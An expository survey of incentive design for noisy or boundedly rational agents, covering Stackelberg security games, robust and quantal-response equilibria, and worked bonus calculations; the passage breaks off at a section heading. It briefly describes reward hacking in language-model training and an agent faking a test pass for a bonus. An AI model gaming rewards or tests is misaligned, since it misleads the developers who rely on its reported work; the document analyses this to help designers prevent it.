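# Designing incentives for noisy and boundedly rational AI optimizers

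## How incentive design is modeled when the agent makes mistakes

Incentive design is the problem of choosing payments, penalties or rewards so that another party, acting for its own gain, does what the designer wants. Economists face it in contracts and auctions, security agencies in placing guards, and AI developers in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In each case the designer must commit to the terms before the other party responds. Most theory predicts that response by assuming a perfect agent, one that finds and takes the option with the highest payoff under those terms.

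Real agents make mistakes, and even a small mistake can cause the designer a large loss. An attacker may misjudge the odds of meeting a guard, a training run may end before the system has found its best strategy, and a language model samples its answers from a probability distribution. The smallest incentive that works on a perfect agent often leaves that agent indifferent, or nearly so, between the wanted behavior and an unwanted one. A slight error can then lead the agent to choose the unwanted behavior and eliminate most of what the designer hoped to gain.

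Researchers account for an agent's mistakes in two ways, both of which start from the same game. Some guard against every response that is nearly optimal for the agent, and others fit a statistical model to the agent's errors.

### Leaders, followers and guards

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be a random mix of actions with known probabilities, and a follower observes the commitment and responds. The model comes from the economics of oligopoly, but its best-known practical use is in security games, where a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker who has watched the defender's habits picks one target to hit.

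Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, set out the standard form. The defender's strategy comes down to a coverage probability x for each target, the chance that a guard is there. An attacker who hits a covered target suffers a penalty, and the defender collects a reward. If the target is uncovered, the attacker collects a reward and the defender suffers a penalty. For each target this gives two expected payoffs:

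attacker: x × (attacker's penalty) + (1 − x) × (attacker's reward)

defender: x × (defender's reward) + (1 − x) × (defender's penalty)

Yang and colleagues built an online game that imitates the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, with three guards for eight gates. One gate has coverage 0.59 and offers the attacker a reward of 8 against a penalty of −3, so attacking it yields 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8 = 1.51 on average. More coverage makes the gate less attractive, and at about 0.73 the average yield falls to zero. But the extra guard time has to come from another gate, which then becomes more attractive.

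Setting a reward for a trained agent also has the form of a leader-follower game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls the correspondence exact, with the reward function as the designer's commitment and the agent's optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, as the follower's response. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of tuning language models to people's preferences. Annotators compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an optimizer then adjusts the policy to score well on that model, less a penalty β for drifting away from a reference policy. The leader is whoever selects the reward model and β, and the follower is the optimizer. On this reading, reward hacking, in which an agent collects high reward in ways nobody intended, is ordinary follower behavior under a badly designed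 commitment.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of a teacher who grades only the final exam, so students skip the homework and cram the night before. In the formal model, the leader has a fixed budget of extra reward to distribute over the situations the follower can reach, just as a defender has a fixed number of guards. But a defender changes the attacker's payoffs indirectly, by moving guards, and has to estimate what the attacker wants. A reward designer sets the payoffs directly, though the trained agent may not pursue them.

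### The perfect response and its tie

A best response is an action that gives the follower the highest expected payoff under the leader's commitment. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is the leader's best commitment assuming that the follower plays a best response and, if several tie, chooses the one that is best for the leader.

Garrido-Merchán's small example shows why that last assumption matters. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes first.

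| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's first action | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader's second action | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the leader plays its first action, which always pays 1 more than its second. The follower also plays its first action, and the leader earns 2. Suppose instead that the leader can commit to playing its first action with probability p. The follower's two actions are then worth p and 1 − p, so it takes the second whenever p is below one half, and the leader earns 3 + p. The leader therefore raises p to exactly one half, where the follower is indifferent. The leader earns 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie by taking its second action, but only 1.5 if the follower takes its first, which is less than the 2 the leader earns without commitment.

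Theorists assumed that ties break in the leader's favor because the optimum is otherwise not well defined, as *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* points out in a footnote. A p of 0.499 is good, 0.4999 is better, and no value below one half is best. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) adds the literature's usual practical defense, which is that the leader can adjust the commitment slightly to make the wanted action strictly better for the follower, and lose almost nothing. The paper also explains why ties keep occurring in security games. An efficient schedule puts neither too much nor too little coverage on any target, which leaves a set of targets that attract the attacker equally.

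The defender cannot always break the attacker's tie by slightly reducing coverage of one target. When guards must follow fixed schedules, that reduction also changes the coverage of other targets. Guo and colleagues construct a four-target game in which the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium is −1/3. Small adjustments to that schedule can guarantee only about −2/3, while a quite different schedule guarantees nearly −1/2. Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor can therefore lead the defender to choose the wrong schedule as well as overestimate the payoff.

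Even where shading works, a small mistake by the follower can still hurt the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is unique and takes one of two forms. Either it is a single action to which the follower has only one best response, or it is a mixture of actions and the follower has another best response that strictly hurts the leader. This is consistent with an earlier theorem by von Stengel and Zamir, which shows that in almost all games the leader can get as close as desired to the optimistic payoff, even against unfavorable tie-breaking. But the closer the leader gets, the less the follower loses by switching to the response that hurts the leader. Security games are valued mainly for randomized defense, so the fragile,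 mixed case is the common one there.

A bonus problem with two tasks shows the difficulty with simple arithmetic. The agent chooses between task A, which the designer wants done, and a shortcut B. The agent gets a reward of 2 for B, and the designer sets a bonus x for A.

| Agent's choice | Agent receives | Designer earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted task A | x | 10 − x |
| Shortcut B | 2 | 0 |

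If the agent responds perfectly, the designer should pay 2, the least that makes A a best response, and can expect to earn 8. But at x = 2 the agent is indifferent between A and the shortcut, B. If it chooses each half the time, the designer earns 4 on average. Paying one cent more breaks the tie, provided the agent can tell 2.01 from 2 and always acts on the difference. The margin, x − 2, is how much better A is than B for the agent. How large the designer should make it depends on how the agent errs.

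(For a trained agent the reward is only a number, and the designer could write down a thousand as easily as three. The cost in the example then stands for what a heavier reward does elsewhere. With a fixed β, for instance, a larger reward pulls the policy further from its reference.)

### Where the errors come from

Suppose the designer pays x = 3, a margin of 1, and the agent still sometimes takes the shortcut. Several different faults could cause this.

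The agent may misread the rewards. In security games, for example, attackers estimate the defender's coverage from limited surveillance, and a designer's bonus may likewise reach the agent through a noisy signal. This is the most manageable kind of mistake. If the agent misjudges each payoff by at most 0.25, it can never pick an option more than 0.5 worse than the best, so a margin of 1 in favor of the intended option is more than enough. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that, in general, when payoffs are bounded, a small error in perceiving them leads to a response that is suboptimal by an amount of the same order.

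Incomplete optimization, where the agent has the right numbers but has not worked out how to act on them, is less predictable. If an algorithm stops once no change would gain it more than some small amount, its loss is effectively capped, but there is no such cap for a learning agent that has never tried task A. That agent has not learned about the bonus, so raising x from 3 to 6 would not change its behavior.

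Developers deliberately make learning agents try unpromising actions some of the time so that they keep gathering information, and the method they use affects whether a larger bonus helps. If an agent has two actions and picks uniformly at random a tenth of the time, it will take the shortcut 5% of the time even when the bonus makes the intended action better, and raising the bonus further won't change that. Under other methods, the agent picks an action less often the worse it is relative to the alternative, so a larger bonus does reduce shortcuts. A decision-maker can also have strategic reasons to choose randomly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) treats random choice partly as a commitment that encourages advisers to communicate more informatively.

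Finally, the agent may have other goals. If it privately values B at 3 on top of B's pay, it will always choose B when the bonus is below 5. The agent is responding optimally to its actual payoffs. The error is in the designer's model, which leaves out the private value. Better training might fix an agent that misreads or under-optimizes, but it could make an agent with other goals pursue them more reliably.

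Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a random term added to a payoff can represent either a player's miscalculation or motives that the modeler left out.

### Near-optimal response and quantal response

The simplest way to describe an imperfect follower is to limit how much payoff it can lose through its errors. A response is ε-optimal if it gives the follower less than ε below its best possible payoff. At a bonus of 3, the agent loses 1 by taking the shortcut, so the shortcut is ε-optimal for ε = 1.5 but not for ε = 0.5. The definition doesn't specify which ε-optimal response the follower will choose. The robust Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment if the follower picks the one that is worst for the leader. In the bonus example, this means setting the bonus high enough that the shortcut leaves the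 agent worse off by ε. The inequality in the definition is deliberately strict. Gan and colleagues show that this guarantees a robust equilibrium for every positive ε, whereas an equilibrium with exact best responses and unfavorable tie-breaking may not exist.

Quantal response comes from psychology. Experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People's answers followed the real difference, but they made more mistakes when it was small. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces how this work by Thurstone and Luce led to economists' models of individual choices, such as a commuter's choice of route.

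Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended the idea to games. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), every player chooses noisily, with better strategies more likely than worse ones, and expects the others to do the same. In equilibrium, those expectations match the players' actual behavior. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and fitted the model to data from several experiments. They also showed that, in the most common version of the model, the equilibria approach a subset of Nash equilibria as the errors vanish. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

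A leader–follower game needs only half of this. The follower has seen the commitment and has no need to guess at it, while the leader can compute a strategy by machine. Yang and colleagues accordingly put noise in the attacker's choice and nowhere else. If option i has expected payoff Uᵢ for the follower, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply the follower maximizes. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes a best response. The quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment against a follower of this kind with a given λ.

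The exponential form can be derived by assuming that the follower perceives each payoff plus a random disturbance divided by λ, and chooses the option whose perceived payoff is highest. The formula follows exactly if the disturbances are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, which has a bell-like shape.

When the agent has two options, its choice probabilities depend only on the difference in payoffs. In the bonus example, the agent chooses task A, the one the designer wants, with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(x − 2))), where x is the bonus. At x = 2 this probability is one half for every finite λ, so quantal response predicts that any imperfect agent will split evenly between the tasks, which is the split that cut the designer's earnings from 8 to 4. At x = 3 the probability of A rises to 0.73 for λ = 1 and to 0.993 for λ = 5, and the designer has to weigh those gains against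 the larger bonus.

The value of λ also depends on the units of payoff. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and the agent's λ stays at 1, the agent behaves as it would have with a λ of 10 under the original rewards. Goeree and colleagues warn more generally that there is no reason to expect a λ that fits one experiment to predict behavior in another with different subjects and a different way of paying them.

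The same formula appears in reinforcement learning for another reason. Many training methods reward an agent for its score plus a temperature τ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. Garrido-Merchán proves that the policy that maximizes this sum for a single decision is quantal response with λ = 1/τ. The randomness then comes from the training objective, and the designer may know λ because τ is a training setting. In training from human feedback, the penalty β changes the formula slightly by multiplying each option's exponential by that option's probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy takes the shortcut 80% of the time. At x = 2 the tuned agent still takes it 80% of the time, and the designer earns 1.6 on average, well below the 4 from an even split.

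The two definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. With n options, the entropy term is at most τ log n, so a quantal-response agent gives up at most (log n)/λ in expected payoff, or about 0.69 for two options and λ = 1. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* uses a bound on the same quantity to argue that noisy choice reduces the chooser's expected payoff only slightly at reasonable values of λ. The bound limits only the average loss. Quantal response gives every option some probability, including disastrous ones, whereas an ε-optimal agent never takes an option whose payoff is ε or more below the best available.

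### What the designer has to know

The worst-case approach needs only an upper bound, ε, on how much payoff the follower loses through its errors. Gan and colleagues defend it by noting that it "requires much less prior knowledge about the follower" than a probabilistic model. The designer need not know whether the errors come from misperception, poor search, a wrong estimate of the follower's payoffs or some mixture, so long as the total loss stays under ε. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a similar approach by the economist Gabriel Carroll, for a designer who knows only some of the actions open to the agent and wants the best guarantee whatever the others turn out to be. The best contract is linear, paying the agent a fixed share of the outcome. Carroll's designer is uncertain about the agent's available actions rather than its competence, but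 both approaches plan for the worst case.

Gan and colleagues report that, except in degenerate games, the leader's payoff returns smoothly to the strong Stackelberg value as ε shrinks, so small errors require only small precautions. This is their response to the objection that planning for a careless agent as if it were an enemy wastes money. The result does not help a designer who does not know ε. If the designer assumes that ε is at most 1, an agent with a private value of 3 for the shortcut exceeds that limit, and the guarantee no longer holds.

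The statistical approach requires knowing the shape of the errors as well as their size, and its proponents think we largely know the shape. Goeree and colleagues' main point is that small, inconsequential errors are more likely than serious ones, so "better responses" replace best responses. Yang and colleagues also see an advantage in modeling errors, because a defender who plans for a perfect attacker fails to exploit the known weaknesses of human attackers and may not be safe against attackers who decide in other ways. This modeling requires data, and De Nittis and Trovò (2018) observe in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* that wildlife protection supplies more of it than airport security does, because poachers strike often. Poachers also put less time and surveillance into each attack, which makes their errors more important to model.

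Researchers dispute how much a good fit to such data proves. Haile and colleagues showed that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behavior in any finite game if the random disturbances are independent but may differ in distribution across options, or if they share a distribution but may depend on each other. Goeree and colleagues answer that applied work almost always assumes both independence and a common distribution, which together rule out many patterns. With two options, for example, an agent can never choose the worse one more than half the time. The reply seems right on that point, and it gives the designer a test. If an agent still takes the shortcut nine times in ten at a bonus of 3, its behavior is inconsistent with the quantal formula at every λ, and the designer should look for another goal or a habit left over from the reference policy before fitting anything.

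## Proofs that hold for every near-optimal response

The robust Stackelberg equilibrium protects the leader against every ε-optimal response. Gan and colleagues work out how much utility the leader can lose in exchange for that protection and how hard the commitment is to compute.

The protection matters most when the standard commitment is a mixture of actions, the fragile case that Bulinski and colleagues identified. They also show that the leader's loss from the follower's harmful alternative is rarely trivial. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and this loss is no more than D is at most proportional to D/W when W is large.

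### The definition and its strict inequality

Write x for the leader's commitment and j for the follower's response. The responses within the follower's tolerance are all those for which

follower's payoff from j under x > follower's best payoff under x − ε

and the leader solves

max over x of [ min over tolerated j of the leader's payoff from (x, j) ]

The inner minimum is the leader's lowest payoff across all follower responses within the tolerance. The outer maximum selects the commitment that makes this lowest payoff as high as possible.

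In the bonus problem, task A is worth 10 to the designer and the shortcut B is worth 2 to the agent. With ε = 1 and a bonus of 2.99, the agent loses 0.99 by taking the shortcut. This is within the tolerance, so the designer's worst case is 0. At a bonus of 3, the loss is exactly 1 and the shortcut is no longer within the tolerance. The designer pays 3 and is guaranteed 7, and any further increase is wasted. For ε = 0.1, the same reasoning gives a bonus of 2.1 and leaves the designer 7.9.

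If the definition used "at least" in place of "more than", the shortcut would still be open to the agent at a bonus of 3. The designer would have to pay 3.01, or 3.001, and there would be no cheapest bonus that works. The strict inequality prevents this in every game. A response strictly inside the tolerance stays inside it when the leader changes the commitment slightly. So if a series of ever better commitments approaches some limit, any response open to the follower at the limit was already open just before it. The worst case at the limit is then no lower than the values leading up to it, and the leader can simply choose the limit. (COBRA, an earlier algorithm for human attackers, used a looser convention under which, as Gan and colleagues point out, the follower is hostile inside the tolerance but friendly exactly at its edge.)

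### What a margin costs

The leader's loss from robustness depends on how strongly it could make the follower prefer the wanted response if it ignored its own payoff. Gan and colleagues measure this with the inducibility gap Δ, the largest number such that, for every response the follower has, some commitment makes that response better for the follower than all the others by at least Δ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is smaller than Δ, the robust equilibrium gives the leader at least the strong Stackelberg payoff minus ε/Δ.

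To prove it, let x* be the standard commitment and j* the response the leader hopes for. By the definition of Δ, there is another commitment y under which j* beats every alternative by at least Δ, though y may be very bad for the leader. The leader mixes the two, playing x* with probability 1 − ε/Δ and y with probability ε/Δ. Under x*, the follower does at least as well with j* as with anything else, and under y it does better by Δ. Expected payoffs average over the mixture, so the overall lead of j* is at least

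(1 − ε/Δ) × 0 + (ε/Δ) × Δ = ε

Every other response now gives the follower at least ε less than j* does, so only j* is within the tolerance. The leader's payoff from j* is a weighted average of its standard payoff, with weight 1 − ε/Δ, and a payoff of at least zero, with weight ε/Δ. Since the standard payoff is at most 1, the leader loses at most ε/Δ.

In the bonus problem this recipe gives the exact optimum. Suppose the designer can offer any bonus from 0 to 10. The standard bonus is 2. The bonus that most favors A is 10, which makes A better than the shortcut by 8 and leaves the designer nothing. With ε = 1, the recipe puts weight 7/8 on the first bonus and 1/8 on the second. The average bonus is 3 and the designer earns 7 on average. (The proof needs only the margin available for the target response, here 8. The gap of the whole game is the smallest such margin over all responses, which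 is 2, because the designer can make the shortcut better than A by at most 2. A designer who used 2 in the same calculation would get a guarantee of only 4.)

The recipe also fixes the two-action game from the first section, where playing the first action half the time earns the leader either 3.5 or 1.5, depending on the follower's response. The leader can make either response better for the follower than the other by as much as 1. At ε = 0.1, it therefore moves a tenth of the way toward the commitment that most favors the response it wants, which means playing its first action 45% of the time and securing 3.45.

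The leader gives up no extra payoff for a margin that the standard commitment already contains. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, with Δ = 1 and the built-in margin set to 0.2, the leader keeps its full payoff of 1 until ε reaches 0.2. The payoff then falls linearly to zero at ε = 1.

The averaging step depends on the follower caring only about expected payoff. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) studies players who also weigh risk, and gives examples in which the leader cannot slightly change its commitment so that the follower's only best response is the one the leader wants, or close to it. In these games, an equilibrium always exists if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, but may not exist if the follower breaks them against the leader.

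A designer may also be unsure which of several types of agent it faces. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) extends the inducibility gap to this case. A positive gap then means the designer can offer a menu of randomized commitments that gives every type a strict incentive to report its type truthfully.

### When the tolerance exceeds the gap

Once ε passes Δ, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly. Gan and colleagues construct a game with five actions on each side, in which both players earn nothing unless the follower matches the leader's action. The five matches pay the leader 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With one choice of the game's free constant, they pay the follower 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, so the gap Δ is 0.1. While ε is at most 0.1, the leader plays its first action and earns 1. At ε = 0.101, a mismatch is within the follower's tolerance, so the first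 action guarantees the leader nothing. The leader must switch to its second action, which earns 0.8. Its payoff drops by another 0.2 as ε passes each of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Gan and colleagues give a game in which a leader in this position does badly with either of two simpler alternatives to the robust equilibrium. One is to keep the standard commitment. The other is to play the maximin strategy, which maximizes the leader's payoff against the worst possible response, however bad that response is for the follower. The leader's payoff is again listed first.

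| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's first action | 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Leader's second action | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Leader's third action | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |

The standard leader plays its first action, hoping for 1, but the follower is indifferent between the first two responses and may leave the leader with 1/4. The maximin leader plays its third action to guard against the third response, and gets 1/4 whatever the follower does. But under the other two actions, the third response gives the follower 1/2 less than its best response, so it is outside the tolerance for any ε up to 1/2. The robust leader plays its second action and secures 1/2, which is 1/4 more than either simpler strategy guarantees.

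The gap in this game is zero because the first two responses tie whatever the leader does. Gan and colleagues regard such games as degenerate because randomly drawn payoffs produce them with probability zero, but a designer's payoffs are not drawn at random. If a bonus depends only on whether a test passes, honest work and a faked pass earn the agent the same bonus. If they also take the same effort, the agent is indifferent between them however large the bonus is, so the designer has to reward something else.

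In standard theory, the leader can delete from the game any response that is never the follower's best, but a robust leader has to keep such a response if choosing it would lose the follower less than ε.

With several followers, the leader can lose a fixed amount of payoff even as the followers' errors shrink to zero. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) assume that the followers settle on the worst arrangement for the leader among those in which no follower could gain more than ε by changing its action alone. In one of their examples, the leader's payoff converges, as ε shrinks to zero, to a value below what it could secure against followers who are hostile but make no errors. With a single follower and a positive gap, the payoff converges to the standard value.

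### Finding the commitment

A leader can easily compute the standard equilibrium by solving one linear program for each of the follower's n responses. The robust version is harder because the leader must also choose which set of responses to leave within the follower's tolerance, and there are about 2ⁿ such sets. Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm checks all of them, so it is practical only for small n.

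They also prove that it is NP-hard even to find a commitment within 1/(2n) of the robust optimum, so in general no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. The proof encodes a puzzle that asks whether some k sets from a list of three-element sets cover each of 3k elements exactly once. Each of the leader's actions stands for one set. For each element, the follower has a response that is very bad for the leader, and the leader can rule it out only by playing the sets that contain the element with a total probability close to 1/k. For each set, the follower has another response that comes within the tolerance as soon as the leader plays that set with more than a tiny probability, and it gives the leader a payoff only in proportion to that probability. So the leader must either almost never play a set or play it about 1/k of the time, and choosing which sets to play amounts to solving the puzzle.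 If an exact cover exists, the leader can get a payoff of 1/k, and otherwise it can get little more than half of that.

Gan and colleagues do give an approximation algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. For an accuracy of η and n follower responses, it checks every commitment whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, with k about log(2n)/(2η²). It also searches around each one, because the follower's possible responses can differ between two nearly identical commitments. With 10 leader actions, 100 responses and an accuracy of 0.1, k is 265 and the grid has about 2 × 10¹⁶ points. The algorithm matters for theory but is too slow to run at that size.

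When ε is well below Δ, the mixing recipe requires solving only n + 1 linear programs and comes within ε/Δ of the robust optimum. Bulinski and colleagues' conclusion that robust methods do not scale therefore seems too pessimistic in this case. The hard games are those with a small gap and a large tolerance.

The best payment contract is easier still to compute. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who sees only the outcome of the agent's work and pays according to it. If the agent has n actions, the designer can fix the agent's best action and the worst action within its tolerance, then find the best contract for that pair by solving n + 1 linear programs. Trying every pair takes on the order of n³ programs, which is polynomial in n.

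Their guarantee also holds without any inducibility gap. With rewards between 0 and 1, the designer loses at most 2√ε − ε compared with the best standard contract. To achieve this, the designer moves every payment a fraction θ of the way toward its own reward from that outcome. The agent's payoff from each action then rises by θ times the designer's old profit from that action. An action can now be within the tolerance only if its old profit was less than ε/θ below the standard one, because otherwise the agent would be giving up at least ε. The designer keeps a share 1 − θ of the old profit, so its total loss is at most θ + ε/θ − ε, and setting θ = √ε gives the bound. If the standard profit is 0.7 and ε is 0.01, the designer is guaranteed at least 0.51. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that in some games with many actions, the designer's loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

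The bonus problem is at the low-cost end of this range. Any contract that earns the designer something must make the agent prefer working to opting out by at least ε, so the designer can keep at most the total gain from the work minus ε. Task A is worth 10 and the agent gives up 2 to do it, so the total gain is 8. The robust bonus leaves the designer 8 − ε, the most any contract could.

### Agents whose errors are small only on average

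So far the agent has always chosen a response whose payoff is less than ε below the best available. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, compare this deterministic agent with one that may randomize and whose loss stays within ε only in expectation. Which kind applies depends on where the errors come from. An agent that consistently acts on a slightly wrong belief is deterministic. If its payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and its probabilities are off by at most 0.05 in total, it never picks a response more than 0.1 below the best. For a learning algorithm with low average regret, or an agent that follows quantal response, only the average loss is bounded.

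An agent with a small average loss can still make a large error, provided it does so rarely. In the bonus problem, let g = x − 2 be the margin and q the probability that the agent takes the shortcut. The agent's average loss is q × g, so an agent with tolerance ε can take the shortcut with probability up to ε/g. The designer then earns

(1 − ε/g) × (8 − g) = 8 + ε − g − 8ε/g

A larger margin costs more in bonus payments but makes the shortcut rarer. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best margin, g = √(8ε), and a guarantee of 8 + ε − 2√(8ε). For ε = 0.1, the best margin is about 0.89 and guarantees about 6.31, with the agent taking the shortcut at most about 11% of the time. A margin of 0.1, which was enough for the deterministic agent, would guarantee nothing here, because the agent could always take the shortcut and lose only 0.1 on average.

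| ε | Deterministic agent: margin | Designer secures | Randomizing agent: margin | Designer secures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.83 | 3.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.89 | 6.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.99 | 0.28 | 7.44 |

Making the agent ten times more accurate cuts the designer's loss tenfold if the agent is deterministic, but only about threefold if it randomizes.

Lin and Chen prove that this square-root pattern is general. Their argument picks a threshold t and calls an error large if it costs the agent t or more. Since the average loss is at most ε, the agent makes large errors with probability at most ε/t. The rest of the time it behaves like a deterministic agent with tolerance t, and the mixing recipe limits the leader's loss to t/Δ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a large error costs the leader at most 1, so the total loss is at most

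t/Δ + ε/t

The best threshold is t = √(εΔ), which gives a loss of at most 2√(ε/Δ). This works whenever ε is below Δ.

In some games, no commitment by the leader can avoid the square-root loss. Lin and Chen show this with a problem in Bayesian persuasion, where the leader commits to a rule for revealing information. In one version, a seller has products of which 30% are good. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one, and the seller earns 1 from any sale. The seller's best standard policy is to recommend every good product and just enough bad ones that a recommended product is good half the time. This leaves the buyer indifferent, and the seller makes a sale 60% of the time if the buyer follows the recommendation. Against a deterministic buyer with ε = 0.01, the seller can recommend slightly fewer bad products and still sell 59.4% of the time. If the buyer's loss is within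 0.01 only on average, no policy guarantees the seller a sale more than about 45.5% of the time. This limit follows the same formula as in the bonus problem, with the standard payoff of 0.6 in place of 8.

The agent's errors can also help the designer, but Lin and Chen show that the designer's gain from them is at most proportional to ε, even when the agent randomizes. In the bonus problem with ε = 0.1, the designer could at best pay 1.9, still have the agent do task A, and earn 8.1. The possible gain is therefore 0.1, compared with a possible loss of 1.69.

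### Choosing the tolerance

These guarantees hold only if ε is at least as large as the agent's actual tolerance. The deterministic model has a hard cutoff, so at a bonus of 3, an agent that tolerates a loss of 1.5 instead of 1 may choose the shortcut and reduce the designer's earnings from 7 to 0. Setting ε too high costs much less. A designer who pays 3.5 to an agent that needed only 3 wastes 0.5. Suppose the designer thinks the agent's tolerance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the agent always takes the shortcut when it is within tolerance. A bonus of 3 then earns 3.5 on average, while a bonus of 4 covers every case and earns 6. Planning for the highest plausible tolerance is better here, but if the range were 0 to 8, the designer would do better with a margin of 4, even though half the possible agents would take the shortcut.

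A plan made for the randomizing agent loses less when ε is underestimated. If the designer sets the margin at 0.89 for ε = 0.1 but the agent's average loss is actually 0.2, the agent can take the shortcut up to 22% of the time, and the designer still earns at least 5.5.

Some sources of error can be converted directly into a value for ε. Gan and colleagues show that if each of the designer's payoff estimates is off by at most η, it is enough to solve the estimated game with a tolerance of ε + 2η, because any response within ε of the best in the true game is within ε + 2η of the best in the estimated one. More data reduces η but may not help near a sudden drop in the leader's payoff. They show that when ε is at least Δ, for any number of samples there is a game in which every learning method has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up 1/2 short of the robust payoff.

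ε can also cover a hidden motive of bounded size. For the agent from the first section, which privately values the shortcut at an extra 3, the designer needs a bonus slightly above 5 and is left with slightly less than 5.

ε can also change which task the designer should aim for. Suppose the shortcut earned the designer 7.5 instead of nothing. With a perfect agent, the designer should still pay 2 for task A and earn 8. With ε = 1, securing A earns the designer only 7, so it is better to offer no bonus and let the agent take the shortcut. The shortcut becomes the better choice once ε exceeds 0.5.

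The remaining objection is that planning for the worst case is too cautious. This objection is weak for a deterministic agent with a small ε, since the designer in the bonus problem gives up only 0.1 of 8 when ε is 0.1. It is more serious for the randomizing agent. The worst-case calculation assumes that an agent with a larger margin uses its whole tolerance and takes the shortcut with probability ε/g, but some agents' errors don't depend on the margin. For example, the learning agent from the first section takes the shortcut 5% of the time whenever A is better. Its average loss is 0.05 × g, well within 0.1 at the margin of 0.89. The designer earns 6.75 from it, more than the guaranteed 6.31. A margin just above zero would have earned almost 7.6, but a designer who knows only ε cannot tell that the smaller margin is safe.

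## Proofs and simulations for quantal-response agents

A designer who knows how an agent's errors depend on the margin can work out how much margin is worth paying for. The quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the commitment that this calculation produces. The leader solves

max over x of Σⱼ qⱼ(x) × (leader's payoff from x and j)

where qⱼ(x) is the quantal-response probability of j under x. The strong equilibrium counts only one response, but here the leader averages over all of them. Tied responses are equally likely, so the definition needs no tie-breaking rule, and because the probabilities change continuously with x, a best commitment always exists.

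In the bonus problem, a designer who offers a bonus of x earns (10 − x) / (1 + exp(−λ(x − 2))) on average. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best bonus satisfies u + exp(u) = 8λ − 1, where u = λ(x − 2).

| λ | Best bonus | Chance of the shortcut | Designer earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 16% | 5.33 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 3.5% | 6.92 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 1.3% | 7.47 |
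| 100 | 2.07 | 0.1% | 7.92 |

The best bonus peaks at about 3.74, near λ = 0.73, and falls toward 2 as λ goes to infinity. Below that peak, the agent is more erratic and responds so weakly to money that the designer does better with a smaller bonus. The best bonus is zero when λ is below about 0.17. The designer earns the least at λ = 0.25. An agent that chooses completely at random earns the designer more, 5, because it does task A half the time for no bonus.

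Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same dip in a simulated computer network where a defender places decoys and an attacker picks a machine. In their eight-machine game, the defender did worst against a moderately noisy attacker. The defender's best payoff was −47.34 at λ = 0.1, fell to −51.19 at λ = 0.5, and then rose toward the strong Stackelberg value of −48.94 as λ increased further.

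A leader who cannot pay the follower directly can still increase how much the follower loses by making errors. *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, with the leader's payoff listed first and λ = 0.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's first action | −3, 2 | −2, 3 |
| Leader's second action | −2.2, −15 | −3, 2.5 |

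If the leader always plays its first action, the follower mistakenly picks A 38% of the time and the leader gets −2.38. The leader does better by playing its second action 15% of the time. That action is worse for the leader when the follower picks B, but the follower loses 15 if it picks A, so its error rate falls to 15%. The leader then gets −2.26, still less than the −2 it would get with a perfect follower. In a zero-sum game, the follower's errors cannot hurt the leader, because the leader gains whatever the follower loses.

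### Ties that split

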